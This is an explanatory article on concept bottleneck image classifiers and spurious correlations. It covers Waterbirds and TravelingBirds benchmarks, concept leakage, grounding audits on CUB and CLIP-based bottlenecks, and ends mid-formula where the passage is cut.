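# Concept bottleneck models and spurious correlations

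## What are concept bottleneck models, and what is a spurious correlation?

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first scores a short list of human-readable concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "hooked beak", and then computes the label only from those scores. A person can inspect the scores and overwrite any that are wrong. An ordinary neural network instead goes from pixels to label through many internal numbers that have no names.

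A spurious correlation is a link, present in the training data, between the label and an image feature that isn't part of what defines the label. Photographs of ducks usually contain water, so a network can classify many ducks correctly by detecting the water. Leaving "water" off the list of concepts in a concept bottleneck model does not guarantee that the label won't depend on it, because a neural network still computes the concept scores from the whole picture.

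Researchers built attribute-based classifiers for faces and animals around 2009, before concept bottleneck models had their name, but neural networks trained directly on labels soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave it its present form. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle*, a survey of more than 100 papers, count two from 2020, eleven from 2023 and fifty from 2025. They attribute part of the growth to language and vision-language models, which made concepts much easier to obtain. They describe two central difficulties that remain. Someone has to decide which concepts to use, and accuracy falls when the list omits something the label depends on. Adding concepts can restore the accuracy, but it makes the list too long for anyone to read.

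### One image, two steps

Koh and colleagues write the model as ŷ = f(g(x)). The concept extractor g turns the image x into k concept scores, and the label predictor f turns those scores into the predicted label ŷ. For birds, they made f a single linear layer, so each concept has one weight for each class.

For example, suppose a toy model with three concepts classifies a photograph of an albatross pasted into a bamboo forest (the numbers are invented). The extractor gives 0.1 for "webbed feet", 0.8 for "hooked beak" and 0.1 for "cone-shaped bill". The label predictor calculates a score for "waterbird" by multiplying these values by weights of 2, 1 and −2 and adding a constant of −1, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.2. A logistic function converts this score into a 45% probability of "waterbird", so the model outputs "landbird".

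The answer is wrong, and a person who can see the webbed feet can find the error in the scores and replace the 0.1 with a 1. The sum rises to 1.6, the probability rises to 83%, and the label changes to "waterbird" without any retraining. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. They tested it on knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

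The sum has no term for bamboo, but the forest could still have lowered the score for "webbed feet". If so, the score lacks grounding, meaning that it does not depend on the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept.

### Training the two parts

Each training image has a class label and a yes/no label for every concept. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using these labels.

In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from images, while f learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives g's imperfect scores for the first time. Sequential training starts with the same g but then fits f to g's actual outputs, so that f can adjust to the extractor's habitual errors. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

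label loss + λ × concept loss,

where the constant λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model turns into an ordinary network that happens to have a narrow layer.

In classifying 200 bird species, the independent model had an error rate of 24.0%, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-ray task, the bottleneck models did as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. Joint training improves accuracy by letting the model shift its concept predictions towards whatever helps predict the label, but this can make interventions less effective. With λ at 0.01 on the X-ray task, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the label predictions slightly worse. Interventions helped the independent model most because its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which are what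 a person supplies when intervening.

Concepts can reach the label predictor as soft, real-valued scores or as hard yes/no values. Soft scores preserve the extractor's uncertainty, but they can also carry information that the concept's name does not cover, which is called leakage. They also complicate interventions, because a person may know that a bird's feet are webbed but not what score to enter. For soft concepts on the bird data, Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and to the 5th for "no".

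In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) classify models trained on yes/no concept labels as "hard" and models that take their scores from CLIP (described below) as "soft". But a model trained on yes/no labels can still pass real-valued scores to its label predictor, as the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues did.

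### Where the concepts come from

Most of the bird concepts in this literature come from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with 312 yes/no attributes for things like wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, supplied each annotation, and the answers are noisy, with one worker calling a belly red where another calls it rufous. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave the result to every bird of that species, and kept the attributes that at least ten species share, which left 112 concepts. Because of the majority vote, a bird with its belly behind a branch still carries a label for belly colour, so the extractor has to learn to predict something the picture does not show.

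Annotation on this scale is expensive, and many later models avoid it by using CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained it on images with their captions, so that an image and a fitting caption end up close together. To measure how well an image x matches a phrase, Kim and colleagues write

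similarity = ⟨h(x), C⟩ / ‖C‖²,

where h(x) is the image vector, C is the text vector and ⟨ , ⟩ is their inner product. The formula projects the image vector onto the text vector. When both vectors have length one, the result is the cosine of the angle between them. Anyone can type "webbed feet" and obtain a score for any photograph, with no concept labels at all.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

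Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the label and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the task is to classify birds by their bodies, the background is spurious, but if the task were to classify them by habitat, the background would be relevant and the feet would be spurious. No statistic computed from the data alone, including the strength of a correlation, can therefore determine whether the correlation is spurious. Even a feature that matches the label in every training image can be spurious.

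The survey distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those that arise when people collect the data. For example, if one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would predict the label only in that dataset.

A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation. Networks learn shortcuts because ordinary training supplies only images and labels, and rewards any rule that fits them. When the background is easier to learn or less noisy than the shape of a beak, training tends to favour the background.

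A model that relies on a shortcut can pass every test on data from the same source as its training data and still fail in use. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite pneumonia-detection networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens visible in the chest X-rays. Such a network can look accurate on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data, then fail at a hospital with different tokens or a different share of sick patients. The 2024 survey describes models that predicted the quality of sheet metal parts from production speed, although the forces applied to the metal were what mattered. In both cases, the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem, but a readable account of the model's reasons might have.

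### Waterbirds and the worst group

Waterbirds is the standard test for shortcuts in image classifiers. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assembled it from two existing collections in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto scenes of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". In the training set, 95% of each group has the matching background.

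A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, whose sizes *ExMap* (2024), a paper on achieving robustness without group labels, lists in full:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 0% |
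| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 100% |

The training counts match the total of 4,795 and the smallest group size of 56 that Sagawa and colleagues report. Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four counts but assign them to the wrong groups.

A classifier could ignore the bird and label an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water and "landbird" otherwise. On the training set, it would be right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95.0%. But it would be wrong for every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be zero. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, express the same quantity as an error, the largest share of wrong answers in any group g = (label,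 spurious attribute).

The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so the background-only rule would get exactly half of the test images right. However, the 2019 paper weights the test groups by their share of the training set when it reports average accuracy, and the rule scores 95% again by that convention. A model can therefore have a high average on Waterbirds while relying entirely on the background. Small differences in worst-group accuracy are also hard to interpret. Each waterbird group has 642 test images, so a worst-group accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

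### Three other test sets

Waterbirds is artificial, and its pasted birds can look odd, whereas CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The task in CelebA is to tell blond hair from dark hair. The spurious feature is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts natural photographs by context into 12,868 sets, such as "cat with sink" or "dog with bench", across 410 classes. In its cat-versus-dog task, the test images show dogs with shelves. The accuracy of ordinary training fell from 84% to 24% as the contexts of the training dogs became less similar to shelves. Kim and colleagues use a version in which the training images show cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while the test images show both animals with shelves. Unlike in Waterbirds, no training image breaks the pattern, so a method has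 no exceptions to learn from.

Kim and colleagues also use ImageNet-Opener, which contains two classes from the large ImageNet collection, can openers and letter openers. Can openers usually appear next to a can, so a model that has learned to rely on the can may mistake a can opener photographed alone for a letter opener.

### Standard training and two repairs

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a network, chooses the weights that minimise the average loss over the training set. In Waterbirds, only 240 training images show a bird on a background that doesn't match its class, so a network can achieve a low average loss by relying mostly on the background. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues (2019) had an average accuracy of 97.3% on the test set but only 60.0% on the worst group. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land,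 which suggests that it memorised the exceptions without learning what makes them waterbirds.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups that do badly. It needs a group label on every training image, so someone must know the spurious feature in advance and annotate it. The method also fails if the network can memorise the training data. Once the training loss is near zero in all groups, there is no worst group left to improve, and on CelebA plain Group DRO scored the same 41.1% on the worst group as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues solved this with strong regularisation, a penalty on large network weights that keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With that penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6%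 for Group DRO, and further tuning raised Group DRO's accuracy to 91.4%.

Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, is cheaper. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network with ERM, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small set in which all groups have the same size. Only this small set needs group labels. For Waterbirds they draw it from the validation images: the smallest group there has 133, so a balanced set has 532. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced sets and average the weights. Their comparison of the three methods gives these test accuracies:

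| Method | Group labels for fitting the model | Waterbirds, worst group / average | CelebA, worst group / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% |
| Group DRO | all training images | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| DFR | a small balanced set | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% |

Both repairs lower average accuracy by a few points but greatly improve accuracy on the worst group. The ERM figure for Waterbirds is 15 points above the 60.0% in the 2019 paper, and Kim and colleagues report 72.6%. This baseline depends heavily on training details, so comparisons are safest within a single paper. The column on group labels also makes ERM look somewhat better than it should. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field, including those that train without group labels, use a validation set with group labels to choose their settings.

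It is not obvious how either repair would help with data like the MetaShift task, where the training set contains no exceptions to give more weight to. Kim and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 66.0% for Group DRO on this task and 62.1% for ERM. DFR could still work if someone first found exceptions elsewhere.

Retraining only the last layer is enough on Waterbirds because ERM already learns the features needed to recognise the birds, but the last layer gives the background features too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy and tested it on the same birds against plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start.

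## Does predicting through named concepts prevent shortcuts by itself?

Predicting through named concepts can weaken a shortcut, but it doesn't reliably prevent one. It helps when the concepts correlate with the spurious feature less than the labels do. Even then, a concept score can leak information about the label or depend on the wrong part of the image.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

The main evidence in favour comes from TravelingBirds, a version of the CUB photographs that Koh and colleagues made in 2020. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of a place. In the training set, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen kind of place. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, always appeared on a forest path. For the test set, they reshuffled the pairs, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead. A model that recognised species purely by their backgrounds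 would get almost every test image wrong. TravelingBirds is therefore a harsher test than Waterbirds, where half of the test images still have the matching background.

| Model | Species errors, original photographs | Species errors, TravelingBirds | Concept errors, original photographs | Concept errors, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
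| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

On TravelingBirds, the bottleneck models had error rates 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, although the ordinary network was the most accurate of the four models on the original photographs. The bottleneck models still misclassified about half of the birds, at least twice their error rate on the original photographs. Their concept errors also doubled, which suggests that the concept extractors had also learned to use the backgrounds to some extent.

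Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to species sharing concepts. An ordinary network learns each species from images set in only one kind of place. Each of the 112 concepts belongs to at least ten species, so the extractor learns it from images set in at least ten kinds of place, and no concept is tied to a single background.

The background still contains enough information to predict every concept, because in the training set the kind of place reveals the species, and the species determines all 112 concept labels. But to predict a hooked beak from the background, a network would have to learn ten or more unrelated kinds of place, whereas the shape of the beak is one pattern that works in all of them. Using concepts that several species share therefore makes the shortcut harder to learn than the intended rule, but doesn't remove it.

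This argument requires the concepts to correlate with the background less than the labels do. Koh and colleagues attach the same condition to their result and don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust. The condition can fail on Waterbirds, which has only two labels and two kinds of background. Webbed feet are common among waterbirds and rare among landbirds, and nearly all of the training waterbirds appear on water, so "webbed feet" correlates with water almost as strongly as the label does. An extractor can then lower its training loss by detecting water, just as an ordinary network can. Detecting water helps much less in predicting a concept such as "black wings", which both crows and cormorants have.

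As Koh and colleagues note, high concept accuracy doesn't rule the problem out if the validation images contain the same correlation.

### Leakage through soft and hard concepts

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) illustrates leakage with handwritten digits. The task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". The dataset contains no 4s or 5s, so both concepts are always false and can't help with the task. Yet soft concept scores predict the label better than hard ones do.

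They can do this because small differences between the scores reflect the shape of the digit. To use invented numbers, a 9 looks a little like a 4 and might score 0.03 for "is a 4", while an 8 might score 0.001. Both scores amount to "no", but a label predictor can learn that 0.03 means "odd". According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this happens because the extractor projects the image data onto a space with fewer dimensions, and the projection preserves some of the data's structure. In a bird model, the preserved structure could include the background.

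The names of the concepts may hardly matter for preventing shortcuts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that bottlenecks trained on random words are still far more accurate than chance.

Joint training can increase leakage, because the label loss also changes the concept scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show this on a toy task with two concepts, where the label is "yes" if either concept is present. With a weight λ of 1 on the concept loss, the first concept's scores varied with the second concept and the label. With λ at 0.01, they very strongly predicted both the second concept and the label.

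They distinguish two kinds of leakage using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ its score and Y the label. Concepts-task leakage occurs when the score reveals more about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

Interconcept leakage occurs when the score reveals more about some other concept Cⱼ than the true value does:

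I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) defines leakage more narrowly, as only the information about the label that soft concepts contain and hard ones lack. Other measures include the LEAK score from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), which checks whether the concepts least related to the label predict it better than they should.

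Rounding concept values to 0 or 1, as hard models do, limits each concept to one bit of information but doesn't restrict where that bit comes from. Both 0.03 and 0.001 become 0, so the difference between the 9 and the 8 disappears. Parisini and colleagues even say that hard models have no leakage by definition, since their extractors learn the concepts separately from the task and pass on only yes/no values. But if an extractor outputs "yes" for "webbed feet" whenever it detects water, the label predictor still receives information about the background.

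A long list of yes/no values can also carry a lot of information. Eight values can distinguish 256 classes, and the usual bird models use 112 such values. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that rounding the concept scores preserved most of their information about the species. They fitted a new linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the concept scores of a jointly trained bottleneck model. The probe identified 69.0% of the birds from the unrounded scores and 68.5% from the rounded ones. When the researchers trained the model on separate concept labels for each photograph, rounding lowered the probe's accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%.

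### What the concept scores depend on

Unlike leakage, which concerns the information a score carries about the label, grounding concerns which parts of the image the score depends on. Even an accurate score can lack grounding. The label predictor is readable, but the concept extractor is still a black box. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have no systematic way to check whether a model has learned its concepts as intended or through spurious correlations.

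The October 2026 audit by Saralajew and colleagues is the most thorough examination so far of that black box for the CUB birds. They first compared the class-level training labels from the majority vote with the crowdworkers' original answers for each photograph. The two agreed for only about 82% of the image-concept pairs, and for only 84% when they kept just the answers that workers had marked as definite. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the class-level label lists as absent, as can happen when males and females of a species look different. In the rest, the class-level label lists a concept that the worker did not see, for example because the bird's pose hid its legs.

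An extractor that followed the workers' answers exactly would match about 82% of the class-level labels, but the bottleneck models in the audit matched about 95%. The workers' mistakes may explain some of this gap. But an extractor can also reach 95% by recognising the species from other cues and predicting its typical concepts, whether or not they are visible, which raises its score on the usual measure of concept accuracy.

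The researchers then tested how well the concepts alone predict the species by training classifiers on the workers' answers for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier was right for 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The standard bottleneck model in the audit reached 72.6%, and a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, reached 76.9%. A model using only the concepts could exceed 37.5%, because the workers' answers contain errors and yes/no labels discard differences of degree that a network can detect, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

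Part of the explanation for the CEM is that its label predictor depends on more than the concept scores a person sees. A probe on those scores reached 69.7% accuracy, seven percentage points below the model's own. With per-image labels, the difference was 15 points, and a probe on the hidden vectors matched the model's accuracy.

To find out how species information enters the scores, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each score could depend on by using BagNets, which compute each feature from a small square patch. They trained the extractors only on class-level concept labels, not on species labels. A probe then predicted the species from the extractors' scores.

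| What each concept score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 pixels, the scores were about as informative about the species as the workers' answers. Most of the extra accuracy of an unrestricted extractor therefore seems to come from evidence outside the patch. The comparison is imperfect because a BagNet differs from a standard network in more than its field of view, and the smallest patches are too small to show a shape or a pattern. The researchers cropped these pictures to the bird, so much of the extra evidence was probably the rest of the bird rather than the scenery.

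Adding the species loss to the 33-pixel model's training made its concept scores more predictive of species, raising the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55%. It also made the scores describe the birds less accurately, lowering concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

### The head stands in for the wing

Because the patches are small, they show exactly where a score comes from. For each concept, Saralajew and colleagues found the highest-scoring patch and checked whether it was near the right part of the bird, using positions that people had marked on the photographs. With class-level labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of the head concepts but only 18% of the body concepts. The extractor mostly scored body, wing and tail concepts from patches on the head. All birds of a species have the same concept labels, and the head is so distinctive that it predicts wing colour about as well as the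 wing does.

Per-image labels reduced this bias, putting the patch in the right place for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts, but only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts. Restricting an extractor to small patches limits how much evidence it can combine, but the training labels still determine which patch it uses.

The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, which should lower the concept's score if the score is grounded in that part. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred, but scores for concepts about other parts fell by only 0.135 when those parts were blurred. In the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the average drop was just 0.034, and blurring a random area lowered scores by half as much. Yet the blurring changed the CEM's predicted species in 19% of cases.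 Someone watching the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of why the prediction changed.

Poor grounding also undermines interventions. If the "curved beak" score responds to the species as a whole, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence about the species. When a person corrects the score by looking only at the beak, the label predictor still uses it as evidence about the species. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions directly, and all of their results come from CUB, whose labels are unusually noisy.

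Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same insensitivity with a different method. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, they covered parts of the CUB birds with black patches. Covering the part that a concept refers to changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For a label-free model, which learns its concepts from a vision-language model instead of human labels, the changes were 0.053 and 0.052. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a tail that the researchers had covered. They conclude that it inferred the colour from the head or the body.

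Correlated concepts are a likely cause. Raman and colleagues ran the same kind of test on simple drawings of triangles and squares, where the shape in one position gives no information about the shape in another. Covering the relevant shape changed the score of a standard bottleneck model by 0.500, while covering an irrelevant one changed it by only 0.052. But independent concepts did not make the extractors fully reliable. The researchers also searched for the most damaging change to the pixels outside the relevant shape, and could move the scores of their deepest models by more than 0.9, although those models had perfect accuracy on ordinary drawings. Photographs are unlikely to contain such engineered patterns, so the covering test is probably the better guide to normal use.

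They also prove a bound on how well an extractor can do without looking at a concept at all. Suppose it already knows some other concepts perfectly, and s of their values each predict the missing concept with an error of at most α. If each of these values occurs in at least a fraction β of the images, some rule can predict the missing concept with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The second term is the chance that an image shows none of the s informative values, assuming they occur independently. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10, the bound is about 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. An extractor could then be right about the wing 92% of the time without using any of the wing's pixels.

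Such a rule fails when familiar parts appear in a new combination. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What You See Is What You Certify* using FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with 50 classes, each a unique combination of five parts. They left ten classes out of training but made sure that every variant of every part still appeared in the other forty. A jointly trained bottleneck model identified each part with 94% to 99% accuracy on the familiar classes, but on the new ones its accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails.

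When the model misread a part, it tended to report the variant that had accompanied the other visible parts in training, which Ngo and colleagues call cross-concept shortcutting. They let the model name a class only if its part readings matched exactly one class description. For birds of the new classes, 93% of the names it gave were wrong, and most were names of familiar classes. The explanations matched the class descriptions but not the birds in the pictures.

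Incorrect training labels caused some of this. Many FunnyBirds images lack one or more parts, and the model had learned to predict parts that weren't visible. After the researchers trained it only on visible parts and ignored its predictions for missing ones, the share of wrong names fell to 60%. Using a separate predictor for each part, given only a crop of that part, reduced it to 0.4%. Cropping lowered accuracy on familiar classes, however, and solved much less of the problem outside computer-generated images. On real traffic signs, 67% of the names for new classes were still wrong.

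### Swapping concept extractors

If concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, one model's extractor should work with another model's label predictor. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tested this by training five joint models on CUB from different random starting points and pairing each extractor with the label predictors of the other four. Average accuracy fell by only 0.49 points, from 70.7% to 70.2%.

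The result was very different on a synthetic task with weaker concept supervision. The images contained coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes. With λ at 1, swapping did not reduce accuracy. With λ at 0.01, the models still classified 99.6% of the images correctly with their own label predictors, but accuracy after swapping fell to 20.5%, close to chance. The concept scores agreed with the true concepts only 51.6% of the time, also close to chance. Each model had developed its own code, which the concept names no longer described. Training each extractor with five label predictors at once helped somewhat, raising accuracy after swapping from 26% to 49% at λ = 0.1.

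The CUB result is compatible with the audit because the two methods test different things. Swapping detects codes peculiar to one model, but it can't detect a shortcut that all the models share. If five extractors all predict the colour of the wing from the head, their scores will agree and swapping them won't reduce performance. The extractors in this experiment matched 95.7% of the concept labels, well above the 82% agreement between class-level labels and individual photographs, so they may well have relied on cues to the species. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. An extractor could use the background as evidence for the wings even if every image had a correct concept label.

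### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most researchers in this field are wrong to treat leakage as a defect to eliminate, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is missing from its list, unless it gets that information in some other way. Formally, a list of concepts C is incomplete when the image X contains information about the label Y that C does not, so that I(Y; X | C) > 0. A model without leakage can't use this extra information, and loses the accuracy it would provide.

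Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck model, which has very little leakage, classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, which added 500 unnamed values to the 22 concepts, reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. It also remained more accurate when a person corrected the concepts.

The unnamed values alone did not make the hybrid model useful for interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained it to predict the label correctly when all of its concept scores were replaced with the true values. With this extra loss, the hybrid model shared an average of 4.3 of its five most important inputs for each species with the independent model, compared with only 2.0 without it. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.5.

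Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the leaked part of the representation, R, contains everything the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Localisation means that information about each named concept stays in the component that changes when a person corrects that concept. If both conditions hold, a well-trained label predictor can use the leaked information and still respond properly to corrections.

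*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that these conditions are not enough, because corrections can increase the error by any amount even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. A label predictor learns to combine the leaked information with the extractor's predictions, including its typical mistakes. When a person corrects a mistake but the leaked information stays the same, the label predictor receives a combination it may never have seen in training.

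They also measured how often this happens. On CUB, they trained hybrid models with different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Even with the extra loss term from the earlier paper, 91.2% of these sequences at some point raised the model's average loss above its level with no corrections. A new loss term that penalises each harmful step reduced the share to 51.4%. The harm was usually small. The worst increase in loss averaged 0.0054 with the earlier term and 0.0004 with the new one. These figures weaken the guarantee of benign leakage more than the practical case for it, at least on test images that resemble the training images.

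### When the leaked information is a shortcut

Espinosa Zarlenga calls it a legitimate concern that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but sets it aside as a general problem of neural networks. However, leakage and shortcut learning are hard to separate, because the sufficiency condition only requires the leaked part to contain whatever predicts the label in the training data, whether that is a bird's beak or the background.

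In the TravelingBirds training set, each species has its own kind of background. A hybrid model with an incomplete list of concepts could therefore get everything the concepts leave out from the background alone. If the model's unnamed values encoded only the background, they would fully satisfy sufficiency. At test time, a person could correct every concept for a cuckoo in a coffee shop, and the unnamed values would still point towards the species that appeared in coffee shops during training. This leakage improves accuracy on familiar data but does harm when the correlation between species and background no longer holds.

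Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, had already found a related problem with images that differ from the training data. They added subtle random noise to test images and then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. A standard bottleneck model was then as accurate on the noisy images as on the clean ones, but a CEM remained much less accurate on the noisy images, an effect they call leakage poisoning.

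In a standard bottleneck model, a correction replaces the concept's score with a fixed value, so once a person has corrected every concept, nothing from the image reaches the label predictor. A CEM instead computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction only selects between them. Both vectors contain information leaked from the image, so no correction can remove it. If the image is unusual, that information may be unusual too. This creates a trade-off, because the leaked information also helps the CEM on ordinary images when the list of concepts is incomplete.

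The paper's proposed remedy, MixCEM, reduces the leaked information when the extractor is uncertain. It gives each concept a fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", and adds a part that depends on the image:

concept vector = fixed vector + (1 − H) × image-dependent vector.

H is the entropy of the predicted concept, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when the predicted probability is 50% and 0 when the extractor is certain. The image-dependent part disappears at a probability of 50% and keeps about 92% of its weight at 99%. In the experiments, MixCEM responded better to corrections than the strongest earlier models on both ordinary and shifted images.

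This works when unfamiliar images make the extractor uncertain, as the noisy ones did, but a shortcut may not make it uncertain. A sharp photograph of an albatross in a bamboo forest contains a normal bird and a normal forest. An extractor that has learned to associate forests with landbirds could give "webbed feet" a probability of 1%. MixCEM would treat that as a confident prediction and let 92% of the image-dependent part through, including whatever it encodes about the forest.

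## Why do bottlenecks built on pre-trained vision models inherit their biases?

A bottleneck built on CLIP inherits CLIP's biases because each of its concept scores compares a phrase with the whole photograph. CLIP turns the photograph into a single vector, background included, and nothing in the design makes the score for "webbed feet" depend on the feet. Training on concept labels penalizes an extractor for predicting webbed feet on a crow. A CLIP-based bottleneck has no such labels, so whatever CLIP learned to associate with the phrase affects the score.

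### How CLIP supplies the concept scores

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) start with a trained network and leave it unchanged. They represent each concept as a vector in the network's feature space. If they have labelled examples, they fit a linear classifier to images with and without the concept and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. With CLIP they need no example images, because the text encoder turns a word such as "stripes" into a vector. They take the concept phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". The score of concept i is the projection of the image vector onto the concept's vector, ⟨h(x), Cᵢ⟩ / ‖Cᵢ‖². A sparse linear layer then computes the label from these scores, and only this layer is trained on the task's own data.

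Defining concepts with CLIP's text encoder takes little effort and works well on everyday objects. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the model built by Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 83.3% accuracy with CLIP's text concepts and 77.7% with concepts learned from labelled images, compared with 88.8% for a linear classifier on CLIP's full image vectors. The researchers warn that the data behind the concepts can reflect biases, and they consider CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in a melanoma.

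The projection formula shows how the background gets in. Suppose the image vector is roughly the sum of a part for the bird, b, and a part for the scenery, s. The score is then

⟨b, Cᵢ⟩ / ‖Cᵢ‖² + ⟨s, Cᵢ⟩ / ‖Cᵢ‖²,

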